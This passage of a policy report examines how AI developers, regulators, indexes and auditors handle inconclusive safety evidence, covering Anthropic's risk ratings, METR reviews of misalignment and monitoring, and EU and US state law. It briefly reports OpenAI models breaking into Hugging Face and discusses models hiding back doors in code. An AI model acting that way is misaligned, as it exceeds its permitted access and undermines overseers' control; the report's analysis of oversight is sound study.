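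Mowshowitz's objection is simpler. Claim 8 rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low", and the total risk can't be lower than one of its parts. If the words mean the same thing throughout, the total can't have been "very low". He agrees that the risk is at least "low" and is inclined to call it "medium".

The two ratings also cover slightly different dangers. In February, Anthropic's definition of sabotage included harm a model does "inadvertently". The August section leaves out honest mistakes, according to Mowshowitz, who thinks much of the damage in OpenAI's Hugging Face incident was incidental to what the models were trying to do. Anthropic therefore gave a worse rating to a narrower danger, so a reader who compares only the labels may underestimate how far its view has moved.

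The new rating had little visible effect on Anthropic's actions. The company had no plans to release Model 2, but it wasn't slowing development overall, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Its staff were already using Model 2 heavily to write software and produce training data.

METR published its review of this section on 20 October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling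 out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

The reason for a low rating matters because it affects how much the risk estimate would rise with a more capable model. In the invented example, the risk from pervasive misalignment was 1% × 5% × 50%, or 0.025%. Someone who thinks such misalignment is much more likely to exist (20% instead of 1%), but that the models are much less able to cause a catastrophe (0.25% instead of 5%), gets the same result and would choose the same rating today. But if the next model were capable enough to raise that 0.25% to 5%, this person's estimate would be 0.5%, twenty times as high.

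### Eleven months without filters

Anthropic also corrected an old rating. It first released models with filters against biological weapons work in May 2025. From then until April 2026, the filters did not run on its 133 million conversations with contractors, according to The Next Web. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post, reports that Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier. When it did, it retroactively changed its February rating for known types of weapons from "very low" to "low".

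The 133 million conversations measure exposure, not misuse. Contractors may also be easier to identify than members of the public, which would make them a less attractive route for an attacker. But when Anthropic issued its February rating, the gap had been open for about nine months, and the company had listed the filters among its main protections.

This unknown was harder to deal with than a failed or inconclusive test, because nobody at Anthropic seems to have realised there was a question. The missing check counted as clear. A company can't list faults it hasn't discovered, but it can allow for them, for instance by looking at how often it has found serious ones before. If its ratings were unbiased, later revisions for the same models and period should lower them about as often as raise them. One upward revision doesn't show that Anthropic's ratings are biased, but a series of them would.

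### The missing answer in the survey

For automated research, the February rating of "very low" rested mainly on the survey of 16 employees about Claude Opus 4.6. In its May 2026 review, METR concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported this rating. It objected to the survey's size, the framing of its questions and the lack of detail in the possible answers. METR's own research had also shown that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR added that Anthropic had asked whether AI could replace researchers completely and so had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before then.

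METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". One employee never directly answered whether the model had a less than 50% chance of being able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. If the missing answer were a "yes", the survey would be consistent with up to 26% of all staff saying yes, instead of 17%.

One answer hardly decides the question, but METR said that it would probably have disagreed with the rating if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research in important fields, and because nobody had publicly reported the model doing so. The lack of reports is fairly good evidence here, since many people were using the model and some would have had good reason to announce such a result.

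In August, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as "low". It still believed that its models fell short of the threshold, but said "we are less confident in this assessment", according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). A Benzinga article on Webull reports that Anthropic's most concrete tests had begun to saturate.

CoBench, a test on which models still had room to improve, asks a model to find the causes of technical problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. Anthropic left out the problems that Mythos Preview could reliably diagnose. Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%, well below the 85% or so that Anthropic thought a model able to replace its research staff would score. But the test doesn't measure how much a model speeds up the work of existing staff.

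### A speed-up of almost two

The threshold for automated research also covers a doubling in the pace of AI progress, if AI is largely responsible. Anthropic calls this a potential early warning. The catastrophe it has in mind is much more extreme, with AI systems improving in one year as much as they would if developers scaled up training by a factor of between a thousand and ten billion. A model could therefore cross the threshold while the risk of catastrophe remained low.

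In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

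METR has a point. If the true figure is as likely to be above 1.97 as below it, and typically differs from it by about 0.2, the chance that it exceeds two is about 44%. The chance would be lower if Anthropic was right that its estimate was probably too high. But a reader of the public version could easily have thought that the company's estimate was far below two.

Whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold depends on the overall pace of progress, so the indicator doesn't settle the question. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold". Under Anthropic's policy, the threshold counts as crossed only if the company determines that it has been, so a plausible crossing has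 no effect by itself.

Outsiders can't easily judge for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on the same day, says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence was open to several interpretations even for people who saw it, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about what it meant, so publishing all of it would have revealed the disagreement without resolving it.

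### "Probably low" and "unknown"

In February, Anthropic reported its doubts about new types of weapons separately from the risk level, as "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". In August, it raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" because of its doubts. Both methods are reasonable, but using both makes "low" hard to interpret. From the rating alone, a reader couldn't tell whether Anthropic had found new signs of danger or had become less sure of its evidence of safety.

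Suppose a developer has good evidence that one danger has a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe. For another, it thinks the chance is equally likely to be 0.01% or 0.99%, which also averages 0.5%. Both would get the same rating. More research on the first danger would probably change little, but research on the second might show either that the developer can stop worrying or that a catastrophe is about twice as likely as it thought. A one-word risk level hides this difference, but a range of probabilities or a separate confidence rating would show it.

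A numerical rating could also mislead. Anthropic says that its staff have no consensus on a specific likelihood for automated research, and an average of their estimates could look more precise than their actual beliefs. People who disagree about the probability may still agree on "low", which makes the word convenient for a company that has to publish an assessment, but it also hides the disagreement. Publishing the spread of staff estimates would avoid both problems, though it might embarrass the company if some estimates were high.

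It would also help to know what would change a rating. Anthropic has listed a score of about 85% on CoBench and a doubling in the pace of progress as signs that automated research has become more dangerous. It is vaguer about misalignment. Anthropic said it believed that it could prevent the harm from a model hiding back doors in code for later models to use, and would invest the necessary resources "if required". Mowshowitz asked it to say when that would be and to commit in advance to what it would do.

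## What do EU and US state rules require of a developer that does not know?

Anthropic could drop its rule on inconclusive results because it had written the rule itself, but developers now also have to obey laws. In the European Union, a developer that follows the official code of practice may release a model only after deciding that the risks are acceptable, with a margin for what it doesn't know. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and New York will require the same from January 2027. Neither state tells developers what to do after an inconclusive test.

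### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale dangers specific to the most capable models. The Act presumes a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. It states the duties in general terms, and the *Safety & Security Chapter* sets out one way to meet them. Independent experts drafted the chapter, and the European Commission published it in July 2025 as part of a Code of Practice.

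The European Commission describes the Code as a voluntary tool that developers can use to show that they comply with the Act. A developer that doesn't sign has the same legal duties and must show some other way that it meets them. By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the whole Code. xAI had signed only the safety chapter, and Meta had refused to sign.

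### One inconclusive result, step by step

Suppose a developer tested its own model and got the same laboratory result as Hong and colleagues. The pooled estimate is that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed, but the true figure could plausibly lie between 0.74 and 2.62.

Every signatory must begin by identifying risks. It must always assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. This is stricter than the company frameworks that drop a danger when nobody can measure it. Self-replication, which OpenAI moved to a research category, comes under loss of control here. The signatory must also follow a structured process to find any other dangers that could be systemic.

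The chapter's introductory principles include the precautionary principle, particularly for risks where the scientific data "does not yet permit a complete assessment". The only stated consequence is that developers should extrapolate current trends when they identify risks, not that they should treat unknowns as dangerous.

The developer must then analyse the risk, using "at least state-of-the-art" tests with elicitation at least as good as a relevant attacker could manage. Some tests must be open-ended and look for unexpected behaviour, which SaferAI's researchers had found no company promising in its framework. The chapter's glossary lists sample size and statistical power among the signs of a sound test. Since the trial had low power, the developer would struggle to present it as strong evidence of safety. It would have to weigh the trial with its other evidence and estimate how likely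 and how severe the harm is. The chapter allows the estimate to be a single word, such as "moderate", which is the kind of rating Anthropic uses in its risk reports.

The developer then compares the risk with its acceptance criteria. For each of the four listed dangers, it must have defined measurable "tiers", which are much like capability thresholds, and at least one tier must be above the model's current level. Suppose this developer has a tier for models that at least double a novice's chance of success. Requiring a measurable tier stops developers from ignoring a danger that is hard to test for, but it could also push them to define the tier by whatever they can measure, even if that is a poor guide to the danger.

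The developer must add a safety margin that is "appropriate" and takes account of "potential limitations, changes, and uncertainties". The chapter's examples of these include weak elicitation, improvements to the model after the test, and people getting around safeguards. They also include the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", so a developer that has had to correct past ratings should allow for further mistakes.

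The chapter doesn't specify how big the margin should be, and in this case the size decides the outcome. The estimate of 1.42 stays below a doubling if the developer adds a margin of 40%, but not if it adds 41%. Even modest allowances can together exceed that. If the developer allows 25% for improvements to the model and another 20% for people learning to use it better, the estimate becomes 1.42 × 1.25 × 1.2, or 2.13. A more cautious developer might start from the top of the range, 2.62, which is above a doubling without any margin.

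Finally, the developer may continue developing, releasing or using the model only if the risks "are determined to be acceptable". A developer that can't decide whether they are acceptable can't proceed, so in that respect the chapter works like a rule-out trigger. But a model that reaches a tier doesn't have to be withheld. The developer can add safeguards, such as filters on biology conversations, and assess the risk again. The decision then depends partly on how well the filters work, and the developer may end up doing what Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.

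The developer must normally give the Commission's AI Office a report by the time it releases the model. The report must justify the decision in detail, including the safety margins, and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification "would no longer hold", which here might include a larger trial finding a bigger effect. It must also contain at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the developer can redact only what national security law requires it to. A result that a company withholds from the public should therefore still reach the regulator.

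### Where the chapter is stricter or looser

Developers must normally have qualified outsiders test the model too. If a developer searches early and can't find any, it may go ahead without them, but it must take into account "the potential additional uncertainty" when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The missing test therefore counts against the model, but the developer decides how much.

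The chapter requires less evidence about older models. If a new model is no more dangerous than a "safe reference model", the developer can skip some of the work, including outside testing. A model that was on the market before July 2025 can serve as the reference without having gone through the chapter's assessment. A lack of evidence of danger is enough, provided the developer knows the older model well and there are no "reasonable grounds to believe" that its risks are unacceptable.

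This saves developers from repeating work on models that people have used for years without a catastrophe. It's less reassuring for dangers that take time to appear or that nobody has looked for. The new model's scores on relevant benchmarks must be no higher than the old one's, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. The developer must also allow a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement errors, but the comparison is still much less useful if the benchmarks are saturated.

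### What the Commission has done with its powers

The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). If a developer's results are inconclusive, the Commission can therefore evaluate the model itself instead of accepting "we don't know".

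The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions. On 11 September, after the incidents with OpenAI's models, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

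The regulator may not know about an incident either. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post, according to a Chinese news report, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). Under the chapter, a developer should report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved, even if it only reasonably suspects that the model caused the breach.

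According to the same news report, an amending law called the AI Omnibus postponed rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Enforcement against developers of general-purpose models still began in August 2026. In October, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offered guidance on who inside a company should manage and oversee risk, but not on how much uncertainty they should accept.

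### Should the wording be this flexible?

Carey (2025) criticises the EU's notion of systemic risk for institutionalising uncertainty. The definition gives some grounds for this, because it covers risks specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which people have had the least time to study. The chapter also calls for an "appropriate" margin and an "acceptable" risk without defining either in numbers, so a company that wanted to release the model in the worked example could choose a margin of 40% and call it appropriate.

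The best argument for flexible wording is that fixed numbers go out of date. The chapter's drafters note that the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations covered a handful of models when it was adopted, and they cite estimates that it could cover hundreds within a few years. A pass mark on a virology test would probably have gone out of date even faster. The right margin also depends on the danger and the quality of the evidence, so one number would be too strict for some models and too lax for others.

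The chapter does use numbers where the science is less uncertain, such as its suggestion of at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Because each developer must report its margins, the AI Office can also compare them. If most developers allow 50% for weak elicitation and one allows 5%, officials can ask why. Such comparisons could make a vague standard more definite, if the AI Office has enough experts to read the reports closely. The drafters thought it needed many more, and recommended expanding its AI safety unit to 100 people.

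### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they assess whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk and how they apply safeguards based on the results.

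The law lets the developer choose its own assessments and decide how to act on the results. It prescribes no test, score or maximum level of risk, though it would be hard to write a compliant framework with no assessments at all. The developer must then follow the framework it has published. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company covered and a much smaller share for the leading ones.

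Under SB 53, a developer with the laboratory result must therefore add safeguards if its framework has a rule-out trigger, and the state could fine it for failing to do so. If the framework has a rule-in trigger instead, the developer can release the model without adding safeguards. In both cases it must publish a summary of the assessment and the result when it releases the model.

The developer can also change its framework without the state's permission, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. A company with a strict rule could therefore replace it with a looser one before the next model arrives. People may also disagree about what a framework requires, as the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex showed.

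The definition of catastrophic risk also limits the law's reach. It covers a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, through certain kinds of incident. A danger can be foreseeable before anyone has proved that it exists, and biological weapons clearly qualify, but a danger that nobody has thought of probably would not.

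SB 53 is even weaker on incidents. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not apply to the OpenAI hacking incident. It requires developers to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. An analysis for the California State Assembly shows that legislators had narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause harm. This removes many false alarms, but the state may not hear about near misses that would have helped it understand the risk.

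### When is "we don't know" misleading?

SB 53 bans developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. It also bans large developers from misleading people about whether they are following their frameworks. The law exempts any statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". Legislators added this exception before the bill passed, and also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million.

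If the developer with the laboratory result announced that its model gives novices no meaningful help with biological weapons, the trial would not support that claim, because the true effect could be more than a doubling. If the claim turned out to be false, it would not be enough that the developer's executives had sincerely believed it. The statement must also have been reasonable, and someone who had read the trial would have known how uncertain the result was.

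"Our trial found no significant effect" is true, but it could mislead if the developer didn't mention that the trial would probably have missed a doubling. "We don't know whether our model helps novices, and our trial was too small to settle it" is much safer. That statement would become misleading if the developer had a second, unpublished trial that showed a large effect.

Honest mistakes are harder to judge. Suppose a company says its filters cover all its traffic, then discovers they had been off for some customers, as Anthropic did with its contractors. The company may have acted in good faith, but its statement may not have been reasonable if it should have checked, so ignorance isn't automatically a defence.

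The ban applies to what developers say, so silence is less risky than an overconfident claim. A developer's public report must summarise the catastrophic risk assessments carried out under its framework, but it can leave out any danger the framework doesn't require the developer to assess. Developers may also redact trade secrets and sensitive security information. They must normally describe what kind of information they removed and why, which lets readers tell a withheld answer from a missing one.

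SB 53 leaves duties under other laws in place, so a developer in California that follows its own framework could still be liable for taking too little care when it was unsure. On 15 November 2026, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. The California Attorney General's office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the suit also alleges deceptive safety claims, though both sets of claims are only allegations.

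### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and a major amendment in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment brought the act close to California's law. It also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. Developers now face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

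The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has the same definition of catastrophic risk, ban on misleading statements and good-faith exception as SB 53, and it doesn't prescribe a test either. But it requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic, while California requires them to describe only how they approach it. A New York regulator could reasonably object to a framework that never explains what happens after an inconclusive result, but would have less reason to object if the framework clearly explained that nothing happens.

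New York also requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having enough facts for a "reasonable belief" that one has occurred, while California allows 15 days from discovering the incident. However, New York copied California's narrow definition of an incident, so the faster deadline won't lead to many more reports of near misses.

A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can write rules to implement the act and may consider additional reporting requirements. It could perhaps ask developers to disclose how uncertain their assessments are. Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the act in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A bill from May, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), would go further and set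 minimum standards for the frameworks.

Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois will require developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance, which neither California nor New York requires. The audits begin in 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor could catch a company that ignored its own rule on inconclusive results, but an audit would not help if the company had never written such a rule.

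### How each regime treats an unknown

The EU chapter mostly treats an unknown as a risk, with varying strictness. A developer that reaches no conclusion about a danger can't proceed, while one with an inconclusive test must widen its safety margin by an amount it considers appropriate. In California and New York, the treatment of unknowns depends on each developer's own framework.

| Regime | What the developer doesn't know | Treatment |
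|---|---|---|
| EU chapter | Whether a model's risks are acceptable | Counts as risk: the developer can't proceed until it decides that they are |
| EU chapter | What qualified outside testers would have found | Counts partly as risk: the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty |
| EU chapter | Whether a model from before July 2025 would pass a full assessment | Counts as clear, unless there are reasonable grounds for concern |
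| California and New York | Whether a model has reached a threshold with a rule-out trigger | Counts as risk |
| California and New York | Whether a model has reached a threshold with a rule-in trigger | Counts as clear |
| California and New York | Whether a model poses a danger that the framework doesn't cover | Changes nothing under these two laws |

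## How do questionnaires and audit templates record an unknown?

Watchdogs and international bodies send developers questionnaires or grade them against checklists. Few of these forms have a separate entry for "we don't know". A developer that has not tested for a danger may get a zero, a lower grade from a panel of experts, or no score. Financial auditors have standard ways to report missing evidence, and outside reviewers of frontier AI are starting to develop their own.

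### What a developer can enter

In 2023 the G7 countries agreed on the Hiroshima Process code of conduct, a voluntary list of actions for developers of advanced AI. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs the accompanying questionnaire, the *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*. Most of its entries are open text boxes, including one where a company describes how it tests whether a model is fit to move beyond development. A few questions take a yes or no, such as whether the company uses incident reports to identify risks.

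A company could write "we have not tested this" in a text box, although the questions are worded as if it does test. A bigger limitation is that the questions are about the company's practices, not a particular model, so a company could describe its methods fully and truthfully without mentioning that its latest test was inconclusive.

The OECD publishes the answers in full under the company's name, and nobody scores them. The OECD warns that taking part does not amount to compliance with any other framework, and it is not an endorsement or certification either, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*. The OECD analyses the answers as a group, and its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* set a deadline of 1 September 2026 for the next review. After the first round, the think tank Brookings found that the flexible format let many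 kinds of organisation take part but made their answers hard to compare.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, grades developers in its AI Safety Index. Its survey for the July 2025 edition (Future of Life Institute, 2025) includes a question on whether the developer commissioned outside tests before releasing its model. A developer that answers yes has to name the testers and answer follow-up questions, while one that answers no skips to the next section. OpenAI answered yes for its o3 model and named the American and British government institutes, along with private testers such as METR.

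A "no" here clearly means "not tested", at least by outsiders. It carries no fixed penalty, because a panel of experts reads the survey answers alongside public evidence and gives each company letter grades for broad areas such as risk assessment. The 2025 indicators also included whether a company had answered the institute's survey and whether it had filed an OECD report. So leaving the whole survey blank could lower a grade, and filing an OECD report could raise one even if the report contained little information.

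The experts can see different kinds of gaps in the information, but a reader who sees only a letter grade can't tell them apart. In a sheet comparing safety frameworks from 2025, the Future of Life Institute entered "No safety framework publicly found" for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which leaves open whether they have unpublished ones. It noted that OpenAI had not explained how it chose its thresholds, and that Meta was deliberately withholding details of how attackers could carry out its threat scenarios.

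Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) leads the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which gives a developer one point or none for each of 100 indicators. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, from the December 2025 edition, gives OpenAI 0 on the indicator for its five largest public sources of training data, with the entry "Not disclosed". Readers can't tell from the 0 whether OpenAI is keeping the list secret or has never ranked its sources. OpenAI gets 1 for naming its web crawler and explaining how website owners can opt out. The crawler question leaves room for "not applicable", because it begins with "If data collection involves web-crawling".

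The EU's form, part of the transparency chapter of the Code of Practice, is more precise about one kind of unknown. Developers use the form to document how they built, trained and distributed a model, and they must enter the energy used for training, either measured or estimated. If a computing supplier hasn't provided information essential for an estimate, the developer enters "N/A" and describes what is missing. Officials don't score the form, but they can request it, and a developer that gives incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request risks a fine.

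The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. NIST asks organisations to document the risks that they "will not – or cannot" measure, which distinguishes risks they choose not to measure from those they are unable to. It also warns that being unable to measure a risk properly doesn't necessarily mean the risk is high or low.

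Recording a risk as unmeasured doesn't automatically require any action. NIST says organisations should stop developing or using a system whose risks are unacceptable, but it doesn't say that an unmeasured risk is unacceptable. The entry is still useful because staff can return to the question when better tests exist. A company that records only the tests it has run would have no list of questions to revisit.

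METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are still behind the frontier, by contrast attaches consequences to an unknown. A company starts with cheap benchmarks and must follow stricter rules unless its model scores below a set limit on every one. Read literally, this means that a missing score triggers the stricter rules. Under those rules, the company must add safeguards or halt development if it lacks "reasonably strong evidence" that the model does not have a dangerous ability. An outside organisation helps decide which abilities the company can rule out. The company must also halt if it can't confirm within four weeks of starting the evaluation that its security is good enough.

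METR left many of the limits blank for companies to fill in, so a company could choose generous ones and avoid the stricter rules for longer. METR also cautions that the stricter rules may not be adequate for the most advanced developers.

| Form | How a developer records an unknown | Score | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD questionnaire | In its own words | None | Publication and a group analysis |
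| Future of Life Institute survey | "No" if outsiders ran no tests; in its own words elsewhere | No fixed mark | Experts take it into account in a letter grade |
| Transparency index | No separate entry; it looks the same as a secret | Usually 0 | A lower total out of 100 |
| EU documentation form | "N/A" for training energy, with a description of the missing information | None | Officials can request the form |
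| NIST framework | As a risk it will not or cannot measure | None | Nothing automatic |
| METR template | As an ability it cannot rule out | None | Safeguards or a halt |

### One developer, two answers

Suppose a developer has earned 40 points on 99 of the transparency index's indicators, and the last one, invented for this example, asks for the results of testing whether its models help people make chemical weapons. The answers "We have not tested this" and "We rigorously evaluate our models for severe risks" would presumably both get 0, because neither discloses any results. The developer's total would be 40 either way, although the first answer is candid and far more informative. If it had run the tests and published an alarming result, it would have scored 41, because the index measures disclosure, not safety.

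Whether an admission earns a point can depend on the question. The first edition of the index, in 2023, gave developers a point for disclosing their safeguards even if they reported having none, so a candid developer would have outscored a vague one on that question. "None" was a complete answer because the question was about what the company does. A question about what a test found can't be answered with "not tested".

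An index could deal with this by splitting the question, with one point for stating clearly whether the developer ran the test and another for publishing the result. The candid developer would then get one point, the vague one would get none, and a developer that tested and published would get two.

Partial credit can make scoring worse by rewarding vague answers over plain admissions. On a percentage scale like SaferAI's, a company could earn a few points for hinting that testing "may" reveal new dangers, but would earn none for stating that it doesn't look for them.

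### How financial auditors report missing evidence

Financial auditors also have to decide what to write when a company's records are missing. Under international auditing standards, they first consider whether the gap is material, meaning it could hide an error large enough to influence people who rely on the accounts. They then consider whether it is pervasive, roughly meaning it could affect the accounts as a whole.

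Suppose a company reports $100 million in assets, and a flood has destroyed the records for $8 million of stock. If the auditor can't check the stock another way, it would probably give a qualified opinion, stating that the accounts are fair except for the possible effects of this gap. If the flood had destroyed nearly all the records, the auditor would issue a disclaimer of opinion, declining to give any opinion on the accounts. Both responses reflect missing evidence and don't accuse the company of anything. If the auditor found errors throughout the accounts, it would give an adverse opinion.

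Auditors treat records that managers withhold differently from records lost in a flood. If managers block access to important records, the auditor must ask them to reconsider and tell the board if they refuse. The auditor may have to resign if the missing evidence could affect the accounts as a whole.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission generally won't accept a listed company's annual accounts if the auditor disclaimed an opinion, or qualified its opinion because it couldn't examine something important. The company has to find the evidence or miss its deadline, so it can't treat what the auditor couldn't check as free of problems.

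AI reviewers could use the same categories. An inconclusive test for one danger would lead to a qualified opinion, and a fault that might have affected most of the tests would lead to a disclaimer. But a financial auditor checks claims that companies must make in a standard form. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that frontier AI companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that an auditor could cleanly confirm or refute, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Cotra therefore worries that talk of "auditing" is premature.

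An AI auditor could still report what evidence was missing. Deciding whether the gap was material would be harder, because that depends on how much the missing test could have changed the risk estimate. An accountant can check the company's books, which list about $8 million of stock in the flooded warehouse, but nobody has a comparable figure for a test that hasn't been run.

### How hard the auditor looked

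Accountants also distinguish between two levels of assurance. Reasonable assurance is high, though not a guarantee, and the auditor states a positive opinion that the accounts are fair. Limited assurance takes much less work, mostly asking questions and looking for figures that don't add up. The accountant reports only that nothing came to their attention to suggest the accounts were wrong. If the accountant looked in few places, that conclusion is weak evidence, like a clean result from a test with low power.

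In January 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit led by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, proposed a similar scale for frontier AI, with four levels. At the lowest level, auditors examine a system for a limited time with limited access, roughly as outside testers do now. At the highest, they check continuously and use methods designed to work even if the company is trying to deceive them, which could make the results reliable enough to support an international treaty.

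AVERI's levels describe how thorough an audit is, not what it found, so they would complement the financial opinions. An auditor could do a very thorough audit and still issue a disclaimer because no adequate test exists. The auditor could also issue a clean opinion after a brief audit, but few people should rely on it.

METR's assessment of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's September model, resembles limited assurance. METR (2026) called the assessment preliminary and based it mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. METR disclosed all this, so readers can judge how much weight to give its conclusion.

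In its June assessment of Mythos 5, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on its capabilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested had solved before, and METR reported that it was "not able to upper-bound" the model's capabilities with these tasks. METR still concluded that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the results fitted the existing trend.

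That conclusion may well have been right, but someone who read only that part could assume that the model had failed a sufficiently hard test. METR reported the gap in the summary, just before the conclusion, whereas a financial auditor would have had to put a material gap like this in the opinion itself.

### Unresolved doubts in a safety case

Many engineers who write safety cases draw the argument as a diagram, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. In a common notation, a small diamond under a claim shows that nobody has yet supported it, so the unknown stays visible even if the rest of the diagram is complete.

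Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed eliminative argumentation, a method in which a team lists every reason it can think of why its argument might fail, then tries to rule each one out. These doubts can be about the claim itself, the evidence, or the step from the evidence to the claim. Suppose a developer claims that its model doesn't double a novice's odds of making a virus, and cites the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. The novices may have used the AI badly, which is a doubt about the evidence. The trial would also probably have missed a doubling, so the step from "no significant effect" to "no doubling" fails even if the novices used the AI well.

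The method can express confidence as the number of identified doubts that the team has ruled out, such as nine out of ten. This score is easy to understand but can mislead. If the remaining doubt is the trial's low power, the claim is still weak even though the team has resolved nine smaller problems. A developer could also raise its score by listing trivial doubts it knows it can resolve.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who work on safety cases for critical systems, have a method called Assurance 2.0 that allows a team to leave some doubts unresolved. The team must record each one and justify why the resulting risk is small enough to accept. This is more practical than demanding certainty, and it gives a reviewer something specific to challenge. But it also gives a lot of power to whoever judges the risk acceptable, which in frontier AI is usually the developer.

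### The headings for Anthropic's reviewers

Under its current policy, Anthropic asks outside reviewers whether the risk report contains enough information to assess the risks, how strong its reasoning is, where they disagree with its main claims, and how the company could reduce the risks further. A reviewer can therefore object to missing evidence without claiming that the model is dangerous, much as an accountant can issue a disclaimer without saying that the accounts are wrong.

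METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) used these headings. Under "adequacy of information", METR found that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places. This check is useful, but a company can describe weak evidence clearly. In October, Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk was low but found Anthropic's report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. An opinion scale like the accountants' would have shown both judgments at a glance.

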